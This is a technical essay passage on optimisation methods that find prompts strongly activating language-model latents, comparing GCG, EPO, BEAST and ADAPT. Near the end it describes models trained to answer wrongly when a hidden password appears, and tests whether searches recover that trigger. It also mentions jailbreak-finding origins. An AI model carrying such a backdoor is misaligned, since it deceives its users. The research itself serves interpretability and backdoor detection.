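
| Replacement | Estimated gain | Activation after the swap | True gain |
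|---|---|---|---|
| B (0, 1) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| C (2, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The estimate ranks C first, although C brings no improvement and B is much better. The gradient is still accurate for small steps. Moving a tenth of the way towards C would raise the activation by 0.135, compared with 0.065 for B. With pixels, the program could take that small step towards C, recalculate the gradient and change course, but with tokens it has to move all the way to C.

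The error comes from the term −1.5(u − 1)v, which is negligible near the current embedding but large far from it. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which describes a search for tokens that models handle badly, criticises GCG for ignoring this error. It therefore considers only tokens close to the current one, where the estimate is most accurate. This would not help with the BERT neuron that responds to "for" but not to the neighbouring words, because a search restricted to neighbours would have to pass through tokens that barely activate the neuron to reach "for".

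Thompson and colleagues mention another possible remedy, which is to average the gradients at several neighbouring prompts. In the example, the gradient is (−1, 2.5) at B and (−1, −0.5) at C. The average over B, C and the current token is (−0.5, 1), which gives an estimated gain of 1.5 for B and 0.5 for C. These estimates are still wrong, but they now put the tokens in the right order. Each prompt added to the average requires another backward pass.

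In a real transformer, attention is a likely source of such errors. It determines how much each position draws on earlier ones. Suppose a position divides its attention between two earlier tokens, and the weight on one of them is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their scores. At d = −6, the weight is 0.0025 and hardly responds to small changes in d. If a token swap raises d to 2, the weight rises to 0.88, but a linear estimate from d = −6 gives only 0.022. A latent that depends on this weight could therefore have an excellent replacement token with a very low gradient.

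*AtP* (2024) identifies this problem in attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing activations inside a model. Researchers also suspected that layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each step of processing, made these estimates less accurate. But *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that the estimates were no more accurate in a version of GPT-2 without it. That test replaced the residual stream before each block. Before the first block, the residual stream is essentially the token's embedding, so replacing it there is much like swapping the token. The test measured effects on the model's output, though, so the errors for latents could be different.

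*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes correcting unreliable estimates with a second-order term that accounts for how the gradient changes. In the worked example, this correction would give the exact activation, because the activation has no terms beyond the second order. The correction is less useful for GCG, because computing it for one swap takes more computation than running the model on the resulting prompt, and running the model gives the true activation.

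### Does a higher gradient mean a better token?

Cardoso and colleagues measured how well the estimate works on 50 latents from different layers of Gemma 2 2B, chosen to include both easy and difficult ones. For each latent, they took the GCG runs with the highest and lowest final activation out of six, and generated 128 new candidates from the prompts along each run. Of these, 64 came from GCG's usual procedure with a longer shortlist of 1,024 tokens. The other 64 came from the language model's predictions, limited to the most likely tokens that together have 95% of the probability. They recorded which candidates raised the activation and how the gradient ranked each one. The runs stayed fixed, so both kinds of candidate started from the same prompts.

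Among the 64 gradient-chosen candidates, tokens near the bottom of the 1,024-token shortlist were about as likely to raise the activation as tokens near the top. But the highest-ranked tokens accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain, so the occasional very good swap is more likely to come from near the top.

The gradient is a poor guide to the order of the tokens on the shortlist, which all have high gradients, but it does help to separate promising tokens from unpromising ones. When Cardoso and colleagues also drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, improvements were more common among those with better ranks.

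Among the candidates from the model's predictions, many of the improvements had very good gradient ranks, but a second cluster ranked near the bottom. Most of the tokens in this cluster were punctuation and formatting. GCG would never have tested the cluster, because it shortlists only tokens with good gradient ranks.

Cardoso and colleagues conclude that the estimate systematically undervalues such tokens. Their evidence is somewhat indirect, because they counted improvements without comparing them with the number of candidates at each rank. Language models predict punctuation often, so some of the cluster may reflect how many punctuation marks the models proposed. It is also unclear why the gradient would be wrong about punctuation in particular. One untested explanation is that a full stop or line break can change how later tokens attend to everything before it, which a linear estimate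 would handle badly. Either way, a gradient shortlist leaves out some useful swaps, and a language model can propose them without computing a gradient.

### Measuring how hard a latent is

For their next experiment, Cardoso and colleagues wanted latents that GCG struggles with, so they needed a measure of difficulty. Let a_s,t be the activation of prompt s after round t, S the number of prompts, T the number of rounds and a_max the activation of the top dataset example. The hardness of a latent is

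H = [ (1 / (S · T · a_max)) Σ_s Σ_t max(a_s,t, 0) ]⁻¹

H is the top dataset activation divided by the average activation over all prompts and rounds, with negative activations counted as zero. Cardoso and colleagues print the loss in place of the activation, which must be a mistake. They define the loss as the negative activation, so the printed formula would set every successful prompt to zero. H is close to 1 if all the prompts quickly match the top dataset example, and it can fall below 1 if they exceed it.

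Suppose a_max is 10 and there are two prompts and four rounds. One prompt has activations of 0, 5, 10 and 10, and the other has 0, 0, 0 and 5. The average is 30/8 = 3.75, so H = 10/3.75, or about 2.7. If neither prompt ever activated the latent, H would be infinite.

Hardness (H) depends on both how high an activation the search reaches and how quickly it gets there. For example, if the top dataset example has an activation of 10, a single prompt with activations of 0, 0, 0 and 10 during the search has a hardness of 4, while one that stays at 4 throughout has a hardness of only 2.5, even though the first matches the dataset example and the second never gets halfway. H also measures how hard a latent is for GCG, and this may differ for other methods. If we choose latents because GCG did badly on them, almost any other method will look better.

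For the next experiment, Cardoso and colleagues used 50 latents from the last three of the six layers, where GCG had done worst. To get these, they divided latents into five groups by hardness and took 5 from the easiest, then 8, 10, 12 and 15 from the successively harder groups.

### The same start can lead to different results

If GCG reliably found the best prompt, its starting point and random choices would not affect the result. To measure their effect, Cardoso and colleagues reused two of the six starting prompts from their main comparison. The prompt that had led to the highest activations on average was a text written by a language model, and the one that had led to the lowest was a string of random tokens. They ran GCG on the 50 hard latents again, three times from each prompt.

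Runs from the same prompt often reached very different final activations. The median gap between the highest and lowest of the three was 0.20 times the top dataset activation, which is a gap of 10 for a latent whose top dataset example has an activation of 50. The runs differed only in their random choices of position and token, so chance has a large effect on the outcome. Thompson and colleagues also found wide variation between repeated runs of EPO on a single neuron.

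The starting prompt had a smaller effect. The model-written prompt led to a higher activation than the random one in 62% of comparisons. Cardoso and colleagues call this a consistent advantage, but the random prompt did at least as well in the other 38%. If there was one comparison for each latent, the model-written prompt did better in 31 out of 50, and it would do better in at least 31 about 6% of the time if the two prompts were equally good.

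The experiment also compared only two prompts, which Cardoso and colleagues chose because they were the best and worst of six, so it can't show that model-written text is generally a better start than random tokens. The model-written prompt may have worked well because it was natural text, or because it happened to contain a few useful tokens. Comparing many prompts of each kind would settle this. Still, some starting points are plausibly better than others, so newer methods search for a good one before they use any gradients.

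### Local optima and missing signals

Even if the estimate were perfect, GCG could get stuck because it changes only one token at a time. For example, a latent for American cities might have an activation of 9 on "New York" and 6 on "Los Angeles", but 2 on "New Angeles" and "Los York". A search that has reached "Los Angeles" cannot get to "New York" without first accepting a large drop in activation. If no other single swap helps either, "Los Angeles" is a local optimum. Thompson and colleagues describe the same problem for two-token words, where changing either token alone makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation. Graham and colleagues argue that escaping may require changing several tokens together. But a ten-token GPT-2 prompt has about 114 billion possible two-token swaps, far too many to test.

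A search can also fail when an inactive latent has a zero gradient, because the shortlist is then arbitrary. Suppose a latent responds to only one of GPT-2's tokens, and only in the last position. Random swaps would find that token about once in 500,000 attempts, so a search that tries 9,600 candidates would have roughly a 2% chance of success.

Graham and colleagues seem to avoid zero gradients by using the latent's value before the activation function, since they report some negative activations, which their SAEs could not otherwise produce. Cardoso and colleagues may do the same, because their hardness formula has to remove negative values. But a nonzero gradient can still point to the wrong pattern. The search may keep strengthening an overlapping feature that raises the latent only slightly. If a latent responds only to a complete phrase, adding one of the phrase's tokens may not raise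 its activation. Graham and colleagues identify this as a basic difficulty for any search that works token by token.

We don't know how often each of these problems stops a search. Cardoso and colleagues directly measured the unreliable rankings and the differences between runs. They infer from those differences that GCG gets caught in local optima, which is probably true of many runs. But a run might also end at a low activation because it used up its 50 rounds or never happened to test a swap that would have helped.

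One could distinguish these cases by testing every one-token swap on the final prompts of failed runs. If some swap raises the activation, the prompt is not a local optimum, and either the shortlist excluded that swap or the search never tried it. If every swap lowers the activation, the prompt is a local optimum, and a better gradient estimate would not have helped at that point. If the latent is inactive on the prompt and on every neighbouring one, the search had no differences in activation to guide it. *Language Model Features* reports that testing all of GPT-2's tokens as one-token prompts took about two seconds, so checking a ten-token prompt should take a few minutes. The test would be slower on Gemma 2 2B, but a sample of failed runs would be enough.

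## Does the prompt need to be readable text?

GCG usually produces gibberish that mixes languages, scripts, punctuation and word fragments, because nothing in the search favours ordinary text. Such a prompt can activate a latent strongly and still leave a person unsure what the latent responds to. One remedy is to reward fluency during the search, much as image researchers penalise noise. But this restricts the search to fewer prompts, so it may reach lower activations or miss patterns that don't occur in fluent text.

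### The case for fluent prompts

Graham and colleagues argue that fluent prompts are more likely to come up when people use a model. They also expect fluent prompts to reveal more about the model's mechanisms and to point to patterns that generalise, whereas a string of fragments may work only in its exact form.

Gibberish can also activate a latent by accident, because features overlap in the residual stream. Suppose a latent's encoder row has an overlap of 1 with the latent's own feature and 0.2 with each of ten unrelated features. If its own feature is present at strength 10, the sum before the bias is 10. If the ten unrelated features are each present at strength 5 instead, the sum is also 10 × 0.2 × 5 = 10. Ordinary text rarely contains ten unrelated features at a single token, but an optimiser can combine them. Someone reading the resulting prompt would look for a common theme when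 there is none.

Some evidence suggests that models process optimised prompts differently from natural ones. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) used GCG to find strings that make a model continue much as it would after a given natural prompt. These strings relied more on tokens that are rare in the training data than natural prompts did. Melamed and colleagues suggest that models have had little training on such tokens, which may give the optimiser a stronger signal. A simple classifier could also distinguish the two kinds of prompt using a few entries of the activation vector at the last token.

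Geirhos and colleagues similarly found that optimised images and photographs produce the same output through different internal processing. However, when Melamed and colleagues set the most distinctive entries to zero, in most layers this changed the model's predictions about as much for natural prompts as for optimised ones. The optimised prompts therefore don't seem to depend more on those entries. These prompts were optimised for the model's output, and a search that targets a single latent may behave differently.

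### The case against

Unreadable prompts can still have recognisable content. One of the natural prompts asked for the web address of a book recommendation website, and its optimised counterpart contained "books", "gateway" and "URL" among fragments and stray symbols. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) reports a larger test that replaced the background text of questions with unreadable versions and left the questions unchanged. Models kept 82.0% of their original accuracy on one set of questions and 61.6% on a second, which was based on simple maths problems and designed so that picking out keywords would not be enough. So models can extract a good deal of meaning from text that people can't read.

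Cardoso and colleagues question whether visualisation needs fluency at all. Prompt optimisation comes largely from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Fluency helps a jailbreak get past filters that reject improbable text, but a latent has no such filter. A jailbreak can also work through many internal mechanisms, while a visualisation targets one chosen latent. This second argument is weaker, because choosing the latent doesn't determine how a prompt activates it. The ten unrelated features in the example above activate the chosen latent, but in the wrong way.

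Some latents also respond to text that isn't fluent. A model can't easily predict the next characters of a base64 string, so a fluency penalty would push the search away from the strings that activate Bricken and colleagues' base64 latents. The same goes for latents that respond to misspellings or unusual mixtures of languages. The most readable prompt may be a poor guide to what these latents detect.

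### Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation

EPO, which Thompson and colleagues introduced, lets the user decide between fluency and activation after the search. It extends GCG with a term for cross-entropy, the average surprise of a language model at the prompt's tokens. If the model gives the i-th token a probability of pᵢ after reading the tokens before it, and the prompt has n tokens, then

CE(t) = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ

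L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ CE(t)

Here f(t) is the activation, and the weight λ sets how much activation the search can trade away to lower the cross-entropy by one. With λ = 0, the search maximises activation alone, as in GCG. For 12-token passages from the Pile, cross-entropy averages 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues therefore treat prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, about two standard deviations above the average, as reasonably close to natural text.

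Suppose prompt A has an activation of 10 and a cross-entropy of 8, and prompt B has an activation of 7 and a cross-entropy of 4. Their scores are 10 − 8λ and 7 − 4λ, so B scores higher only when the weight λ is above 0.75. If the latent's activations were ten times as large, λ would have to be above 7.5. A weight that suits one latent can therefore be far too large or too small for another.

EPO deals with this by using several weights at once. In the original experiments, it kept eight prompts, each assigned to a different weight between 0.1 and 10, with each weight about 1.9 times the previous one. Every round worked as follows:

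1. Draw up GCG's shortlists for each of the eight prompts, using the gradient of the whole objective, including the fluency term.
2. Make 32 new versions of each prompt, each with one token replaced from the shortlists.
3. Pool all 256 versions and, for each of the eight weights, keep the one with the highest score.

A version can win under several weights and so fill several places. In the example, the four lowest weights (0.10, 0.19, 0.37 and 0.72) would all select A, and the other four would select B. Thompson and colleagues tried requiring eight different winners, but this worked substantially worse.

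The aim is to trace the Pareto frontier, which consists of the prompts that no other prompt beats on both activation and fluency. A weighted sum can miss some of these. For example, a prompt C with an activation of 8.2 and a cross-entropy of 6 would be more fluent than A and more activating than B, but it wouldn't have the highest score at any weight. At λ = 0.75, it scores 3.7, while A and B each score 4. To be selected at that weight, C would need an activation above 8.5, the midpoint of A's and B's activations. A user who wants a compromise should therefore look through all the prompts that the search tried, as well as the final eight.

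Like GCG, EPO often gets stuck, so every 30 rounds it restarts from a single prompt. It draws a random weight between 0.667 and 6, keeps the prompt that scores best at that weight, and discards the others. The prompts are worse right after a restart, but within ten rounds they are typically better than before across the whole range of fluency. A full run has 300 rounds and tests 76,800 candidates.

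Thompson and colleagues first illustrated the trade-off with prompts meant to make Pythia-12B predict the word "dog". They measured success by the margin between the model's score for "dog" and its score for the best alternative. They rejected prompts containing "dog" because the search otherwise tended to repeat the target word. The most fluent result, "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a", had a cross-entropy of 4.3, but the model still scored another word 1.58 higher than "dog". The prompt "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" succeeded, with a margin of 3.24 and a cross-entropy of 5.3. The highest margin, 4.62, came from a string that began "canine reading Bh triv" and had a cross-entropy of 9.8. This string was much harder to read than the previous prompt and added little to the margin.

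### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues published EPO in early 2024, testing it on neurons and random directions and leaving SAE latents to later work. Their most detailed case was a Pythia-12B neuron that responds to phrases like "for example". EPO found fluent prompts that activate this neuron, including one ending in "so for example" that had an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. It also revealed that the neuron responds to the Spanish "ejemplo" and to misspellings such as "exmaple", which a dataset search would need a very large corpus to find.

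Other prompts combined several phrases for introducing an example. One ended in "(ie example, if" and another in "example f.ie.". Thompson and colleagues took these as a sign that the neuron detects several phrases and responds more strongly when more than one is present. The second prompt had a cross-entropy of 8.02, well outside the range of natural text, so a strict fluency limit would have removed it. The first prompt, at 3.81, would have remained, and it supports much the same interpretation.

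They ran EPO 60 times on this neuron from different random prompts. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6, so a single run may find no fluent prompt that activates the neuron. Across all the runs, EPO did better than dataset search. At a cross-entropy of 4, its prompts activated the neuron by 1 to 1.5 more than the best examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. This comparison uses the best results of 60 EPO runs and one search of the corpus.

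Higher activation did not always make a neuron easier to understand. For another neuron, in layer 3, EPO reached a higher activation than the top dataset example's 4.6. But some of its prompts contained words for components, while others contained numbered list items or the word "depending", and Thompson and colleagues could not find a clear interpretation.

To compare the methods more broadly, they chose 50 random directions in the residual stream at each of seven layers and looked for prompts whose activation vectors pointed as far as possible along each one. They ran EPO, searched 100 million tokens of the Pile, and tried 1,024 prompts made of random tokens. Some directions are much easier to reach than others, so they expressed each result in standard deviations above the average for the random prompts.

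Without a fluency requirement, EPO scored highest. When only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 were counted, the dataset search did slightly better, although the results were broadly similar. Much of EPO's advantage therefore came from text unlike anything in the corpus. Still, when prompts could score up to three standard deviations below the best result, EPO's had about the same cross-entropy as passages from the Pile. Random directions also differ from SAE latents as targets. A latent may respond to a specific pattern that the corpus lacks, in which case searching for fluent prompts would help more.

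### Applying EPO to SAE latents

Shabalin and colleagues applied EPO to SAE latents later in 2024. They began with an arbitrarily chosen GPT-2 latent that seemed to respond to text about legalising or decriminalising something. On the first try, EPO produced a mostly readable prompt that activated the latent more than any example from about 3 million tokens of text. That is a small corpus, so beating it doesn't show that the prompt came close to the latent's maximum activation.

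They then used a modified version of EPO on latents from Gemma 1 2B, an older Google model. In addition to swaps from the gradient shortlist, this version tried tokens to which the language model assigned high probability, and sometimes changed several tokens at once or moved a token to another position. Each run tested up to 768,000 candidates, ten times as many as in the original experiments. For most latents, the resulting prompts fit the same interpretation as the top dataset examples.

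One latent was an exception. Shabalin and colleagues had thought, based on its dataset examples and Neuronpedia label, that it responded to statements that something is prohibited. The optimised prompts were mainly about meetings, so the researchers concluded that their first interpretation was wrong. The result is useful but needs a further test, because the latent might respond moderately to prohibitions and strongly to meetings. One could measure its activation on ordinary sentences about prohibitions that don't mention meetings, and on sentences about meetings where nothing is prohibited.

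Such a test is more important because Shabalin and colleagues scored the Gemma prompts with the decoder direction. A prompt can score well this way without activating the latent, as may have happened with the fragment "shenan". Fluent prompts can fail in the same way, but running the final prompts through the encoder would show whether they activate the latent.

They also found that a higher fluency weight doesn't necessarily make a prompt more informative. One latent, for warnings about explicit material, seemed to depend only on the few tokens just before it activates. A higher weight can make the earlier part of the prompt read well, but readers learn little about the latent from that text. Someone who sees only the fluent prompt might still think the latent responds to the prompt's subject.

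### Predictable text is not always readable

Cross-entropy measures how predictable a text is to a particular model, and a model can assign high probability to very odd text. Gemma, for example, gave high probabilities to fragments such as "increa", "secon" and "maneu" at the start of a text. The fluency penalty therefore favoured these fragments, and they dominated the first position of the optimised prompts. Shabalin and colleagues fixed this by placing the usual opening of a chat message before each prompt, so that the model was predicting how a user's message would begin.

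Repetition is a more common problem. Once a word has occurred several times in a row, a language model assigns a high probability to another repetition. Suppose a prompt repeats "quite" ten times, and the surprisal is 10 at the first token, 6 at the second, 2 at the third and 0.5 at each of the remaining seven. The cross-entropy is (10 + 6 + 2 + 3.5)/10 = 2.15, well below the 3.7 of natural passages, and more repetitions would lower it further. If the repetitions also raise the activation, the fluency term will not steer the search away from them.

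Shabalin and colleagues found that some of the most activating prompts for a latent for the word "quite" consisted largely of that word, so they displayed more fluent prompts with lower activations instead. But repetition isn't always an artefact. Another of their latents seemed to respond to repeated tokens in general, so a repetitive prompt is the right result for it.

Graham and colleagues deal with this by counting only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range they chose to match human-written text. The lower limit removes many repetitive prompts, but it would also remove highly predictable natural text, such as a standard legal notice. They acknowledge that cross-entropy favours generic sentences and depends on the model used to measure it, although it agreed closely with human ratings of fluency in one of their tests. The model used to measure fluency can differ from the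 one under study, as long as both use the same tokens. Thompson and colleagues report that using larger models for this led to prompts that people found easier to understand.

### Rewriting the prompt during the search

Single-token swaps can leave EPO stuck in a local optimum, so Graham and colleagues developed two variants that occasionally rewrite much of the prompt in one step.

EPO-Assist uses another language model, GPT-4o, to write new prompts. Every 50 rounds, it sends GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by activation, with instructions to look for patterns in the best ones and write new examples in natural language. Some must be grammatical paraphrases of high-ranking prompts and at least one must stay close to the best, while the others should test different ideas about what activates the latent. Because the prompts have a fixed length, GPT-4o also marks whether to trim each example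 from the left or the right. EPO-Assist then adds the new prompts to the search, which continues to refine them with gradients.

For example, if the search has found "cannabis" and "legalised" among unrelated fragments, GPT-4o might write a sentence about a change in the law that uses both words. GPT-4o is not given the latent's label or dataset examples, so it cannot reproduce errors in them. It may still infer the wrong pattern from a few poor prompts.

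The helper model also has to balance fluency against activation. On a related task, Graham and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The prompts became more fluent (average cross-entropy fell from 8.5 to 5.4) but had less effect on the target. GPT-4o had stayed closer to the original prompts and preserved more of what the gradient search had found.

EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the tokens where the latent's activation is highest. It also keeps each of the other tokens with 25% probability, to give LLaDA some fixed points to build a sentence around. LLaDA then replaces the rest. In the benchmark's 36-token prompts, EPO-Inpainting keeps 9 tokens for their activation and about 7 at random, and LLaDA rewrites about 20.

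This rule can fail because the token where a latent activates may not be the token that causes it to activate. Shabalin and colleagues describe a latent for antonyms that activates on the word "and" in "left and right". EPO-Inpainting would keep "and", but it might replace "left", which the latent presumably depends on. The evolutionary selection can discard the failed rewrite, but the work of generating it is wasted. One could instead keep the tokens whose removal lowers the activation most, but this requires running the model once for each token.

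In tests that counted only prompts within the fluency range, both variants reached higher activations than plain EPO on most latents. The variants make it easier to find fluent, strongly activating prompts, but those tests don't measure whether requiring fluency helps.

### Does a fluency penalty help the search?

Even if readability doesn't matter, a penalty on unnatural text could conceivably help the search find higher activations. Gibberish may contain many local optima, and the penalty might steer the search away from them. Cardoso and colleagues tested this by running GCG on their 50 hard latents with penalty weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Stronger penalties led to lower activations across the set, which is evidence against the idea. Human raters found the prompts about as interpretable with a weight of 1 as with no penalty.

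The experiment applied the penalty from the first round, when it may do the most harm. Suppose the search starts from random tokens, and one swap would lower the cross-entropy by 0.5 while another would raise the activation by 4. With a penalty weight of 9, the first swap improves the score by 4.5, so the search chooses it. The early rounds may then go towards making the text more predictable before the search has found anything that activates the latent. After that, adding a token that activates it may mean breaking up a fluent sentence.

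ADAPT, their own method, delays most of the penalty. Its weight at round t is

λₜ = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s(t − t_mid)))

where λ_max is the highest weight, t_mid is the round at which the weight rises fastest, and s sets how sudden the rise is. With λ_max = 3, t_mid = 15 and s = 0.5, the weight is about 0.02 at round 5, 1.5 at round 15 and 2.98 at round 25. Users can also set a threshold so that only cross-entropy above it counts. With a threshold of 6, a prompt with a cross-entropy of 5 has no penalty, and one with 8 has a penalty of 2λₜ.

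Cardoso and colleagues point out that their GCG experiment therefore doesn't directly test the penalty used in ADAPT. A direct test would require running ADAPT with the delayed penalty, with the same penalty from the start, and with no penalty. Their experiment also used the same four penalty weights for every latent, although latents vary widely in how strongly they activate. A weight of 9 may dominate when a latent's highest activation is 10 but hardly matter when it is 200. Scaling the weight by each latent's top dataset activation would make the comparison fairer.

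EPO's results are also weak evidence about fluency. EPO reached lower activations than GCG in most of Cardoso and colleagues' comparisons, but they attribute this partly to how EPO selects prompts. All of EPO's prompts compete in one pool, so the descendants of a single good prompt soon take most of the places. GCG improved six prompts independently, which gave it six chances to avoid a poor local optimum. Running EPO with six separate populations would show how much of the difference comes from the selection rule.

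### Interpreting gibberish one token at a time

Researchers can also leave the prompt unreadable and look for the parts that matter. Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacement tokens from the gradient shortlist at each position. If even the best replacement lowers the activation sharply, the exact token is important. If only some replacements do, the position matters but several tokens would work there. For one neuron in layer 2 of Pythia-12B, the important tokens were near the end of the prompt, while a neuron in layer 17 also depended on much earlier ones.

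A gibberish prompt may have only a few such tokens. Melamed and colleagues removed tokens from their optimised prompts one at a time and found that a single token usually had by far the largest effect on the model's output, while most had very little. A single token usually dominated in the natural prompts too. But this test can miss tokens that substitute for each other. If either "ie" or "example" is enough to activate a neuron, removing just one of them may change little, so both will look unimportant.

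After finding the tokens that matter, a researcher can write an ordinary sentence containing them and measure the latent's activation on it. If the activation stays high, the sentence is a readable example, obtained without restricting the search. If it drops, the latent may respond only to an unusual arrangement of those tokens, or the gibberish may have activated it through an accidental combination of overlapping features. Restoring the discarded tokens a few at a time would help to distinguish these cases, because the activation should recover gradually if the combination was accidental, but abruptly if the latent responds to a specific pattern and its missing part is restored.

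## How does hybrid search combine the methods, and which latents remain hard?

GCG improves a complete prompt, so it needs one to start from. ADAPT finds good starting prompts with a form of beam search, which builds a prompt from a single token. It then refines these prompts by swapping tokens, since beam search can't revise what it has built. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents that Cardoso and colleagues tested, but some kinds of latent are still hard to activate.

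### Beam search

Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues published BEAST in 2024 as a fast way to find jailbreaks. Cardoso and colleagues removed the parts specific to jailbreaks, leaving a plain beam search. The program keeps a set of prompts, called the beam. At each step, it samples several likely next tokens for each prompt from the language model's predictions and appends each token to a copy of the prompt. It then measures the latent's activation on each extended prompt and keeps the prompts with the highest activations as the next beam. Cardoso and colleagues used a beam of 128 prompts with 32 continuations each, so a full step tests 4,096 candidates, and ten steps produce a ten-token prompt.

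BEAST is fast because it needs no gradients. The forward pass that measures a candidate's activation also produces the next-token predictions needed for the following step.

The weakness comes from reading the activation at the last token. Suppose a latent responds only to the token "foo". Once a prompt ends in "foo", appending any other token lowers the activation to zero, so the best continuation is another "foo", and the search ends up with "foo foo foo". A better prompt may exist, since the activation might be 5 on "foo" alone and 12 on "the old foo". To find "the old foo" by appending, the search would have to keep "the" and then "the old" in the beam, even though both have zero activation, as do thousands of other prompts.

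Scoring prompts by their highest activation at any token would stop the repetition, but adding other words after "foo" still couldn't raise the activation there from 5 to 12, because later tokens don't influence earlier ones. The search would have to change the text before "foo".

### Building the starting prompts

ADAPT therefore adds a second operation to beam search: inserting a token in the middle of a prompt. The program picks a random position and samples a likely token from the model's predictions for that position. Inserting "old" into "the foo" gives "the old foo", which keeps the trigger at the end and changes its context. The predictions depend only on the text to the left, so the inserted token may fit badly with what follows, but the program can discard it if the activation drops.

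The search begins with 5,000 single-token prompts and runs three beams side by side, each with its own starting set. Each beam keeps 30 prompts and tries 32 extensions of each prompt. The search uses three beams because GCG's results vary so much between runs. If one beam settles on a poor pattern, the other two may still find a good one.

At the end, ADAPT keeps the best prompts found at any step, not just the longest ones, so the next phase can start with prompts of different lengths. For example, if "foo" alone activates the latent more than any longer prompt, ADAPT keeps "foo".

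### Two sources of swaps

The second phase lasts 25 rounds. In each round, the program changes the prompts using one of two methods, picked with equal probability. One is GCG's method, which draws replacements from the 512 tokens with the best gradient estimates. The other samples replacements from the language model's predictions.

The two methods miss different tokens. The gradient estimate often undervalues useful punctuation and formatting, which the model readily predicts. The model rarely proposes tokens that are unlikely in context, such as a fragment of code in the middle of a sentence, but these may have a high gradient.

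ADAPT makes 32 new versions of every prompt per round. Model-guided swaps need no backward pass, so ADAPT keeps 20 prompts in model-guided rounds and 10 in gradient rounds, which gives 640 and 320 candidates respectively. If a prompt is still shorter than ten tokens, a model-guided round inserts a token instead of replacing one. Users can also make changes more frequent near the end of the prompt, which seems sensible when the activation is read at the last token.

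### Groups and slots

After each round, ADAPT groups the prompts by the beam they came from and guarantees each of the three groups two slots for its best prompts so far. If it simply kept the prompts with the highest activations, minor variations of one prompt could soon fill every slot, which is how Cardoso and colleagues explain EPO's weak results.

All groups compete for the remaining slots, of which there are 4 before a gradient round and 14 before a model-guided one. No group can take more than twice its proportional share. With 4 slots and 3 groups, the limit is 2.67, so a group can take at most 2.

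Cardoso and colleagues write that the free slots go to the candidates that improve most on their own group's previous best. Suppose the previous best activation was 30 in group A and 12 in group B. After the guaranteed slots are filled, the remaining candidates have activations of 29 and 28 in group A, and 15 and 14 in group B. Group B's candidates come first because they beat their group's previous best by 3 and 2, while group A's fall short by 1 and 2. This directs effort towards prompts that are still improving. However, the paper's pseudocode fills the free slots by score, which would put group A's candidates first. The cap on each group would still limit how many slots group A could take.

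Keeping the groups separate also lets one run return several unrelated prompts for the same latent, which helps if the latent has more than one facet. Users who only want the highest activation can set a round after which the groups merge and all prompts compete directly.

### When fluency begins to count

These places go to the candidates with the highest activation minus the delayed fluency penalty. Cardoso and colleagues set the penalty's maximum weight to 3. Suppose one candidate's activation is 4 higher than another's, but its cross-entropy is also 3 higher, and both are above the fluency threshold. With a midpoint of round 15 and a steepness of 0.5, the first candidate's penalty is only 0.06 larger at round 5, so that candidate wins. At round 25, its penalty is 8.9 larger, and the more fluent candidate wins.

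The midpoint matters because a run has only 25 rounds. With a midpoint of 20, the weight would exceed half its maximum only in the last five rounds. When the run ends, ADAPT returns the surviving prompt with the highest activation, regardless of fluency, so the penalty affects which prompts survive but not the final choice among them.

### Which parts of ADAPT matter?

Cardoso and colleagues support most of these design choices with experiments on GCG. They showed that its results vary between runs, that its gradient estimate misses useful tokens, and that a constant fluency penalty lowers the activations it reaches. These findings are good reasons to try each part of ADAPT, but they did not remove the parts one at a time to measure each one's effect, so we don't know whether the middle insertions, the separate groups or the delayed penalty improve the results.

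ADAPT and GCG also test different numbers of candidates. If each of ADAPT's three beams extends all 30 of its prompts 32 times, ADAPT tests 2,880 candidates per step, while GCG tests 192 per round across its six prompts. ADAPT's early candidates take less compute because they are short and need no gradients, but some of its advantage could come from trying more prompts.

The evidence for combining beam search with gradients is better. GCG and BEAST often fail on different latents, with GCG doing better in early layers and BEAST slightly better in the last ones. A simple control would be to run both methods separately and keep the better prompt for each latent. ADAPT would need to beat this control to show that refining the prompts from the beam search adds something beyond a second attempt at each latent.

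### Latents for one rare token

Some latents respond only to a single rare token, which Cardoso and colleagues describe as very hard to find. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a ten-token prompt has about 2.56 million possible single-token swaps. GCG tests 32 of them per prompt in each round. Without guidance, a full run would almost never test the right one.

The gradient can greatly improve these odds, but only if it ranks the right token in the top 512 while the latent is still inactive. ADAPT's 5,000 starting tokens cover at most 2% of the vocabulary. Half of the rounds that follow rely on tokens that are likely under the model, which a rare token usually isn't.

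For these latents, a more reliable approach is to test every token in the vocabulary, as the essay *Language Model Features* did for neurons in GPT-2. For Gemma, this requires 256,000 very short prompts, and a single pass through them can record the activations of every latent in the SAE. The test will find any latent that responds to a token regardless of context. It will miss a latent that responds to "the" only in legal documents, but the results could still suggest starting tokens for a longer search.

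Graham and colleagues found that EPO and its variants reached the highest activations, relative to the top dataset example, on latents with a diverse vocabulary and the lowest on those that respond to one word. These methods also did much better on regional latents than on local ones. But a low ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the search failed. A corpus contains thousands of uses of the word "off", so the top dataset example for an "off" latent may already be close to the maximum, which leaves little room for improvement.

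### Patterns that need several tokens

A search that swaps one token at a time gets no guidance towards a phrase that has no effect until it is complete. If one token of a two-token phrase already produces a small activation, the search can find that token first and then the other.

Graham and colleagues tested this difficulty with models they had trained to respond to a hidden password. The models normally answered science questions correctly, but gave wrong answers if the prompt contained the password. The password was "flower" in one model, "blooming flower" in another and "lovely blooming flower" in a third. The researchers did not give the search methods the password, so the methods could only look for prompts that made wrong answers more likely.

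| Password | Recovered by EPO | Recovered by GCG |
|---|---|---|
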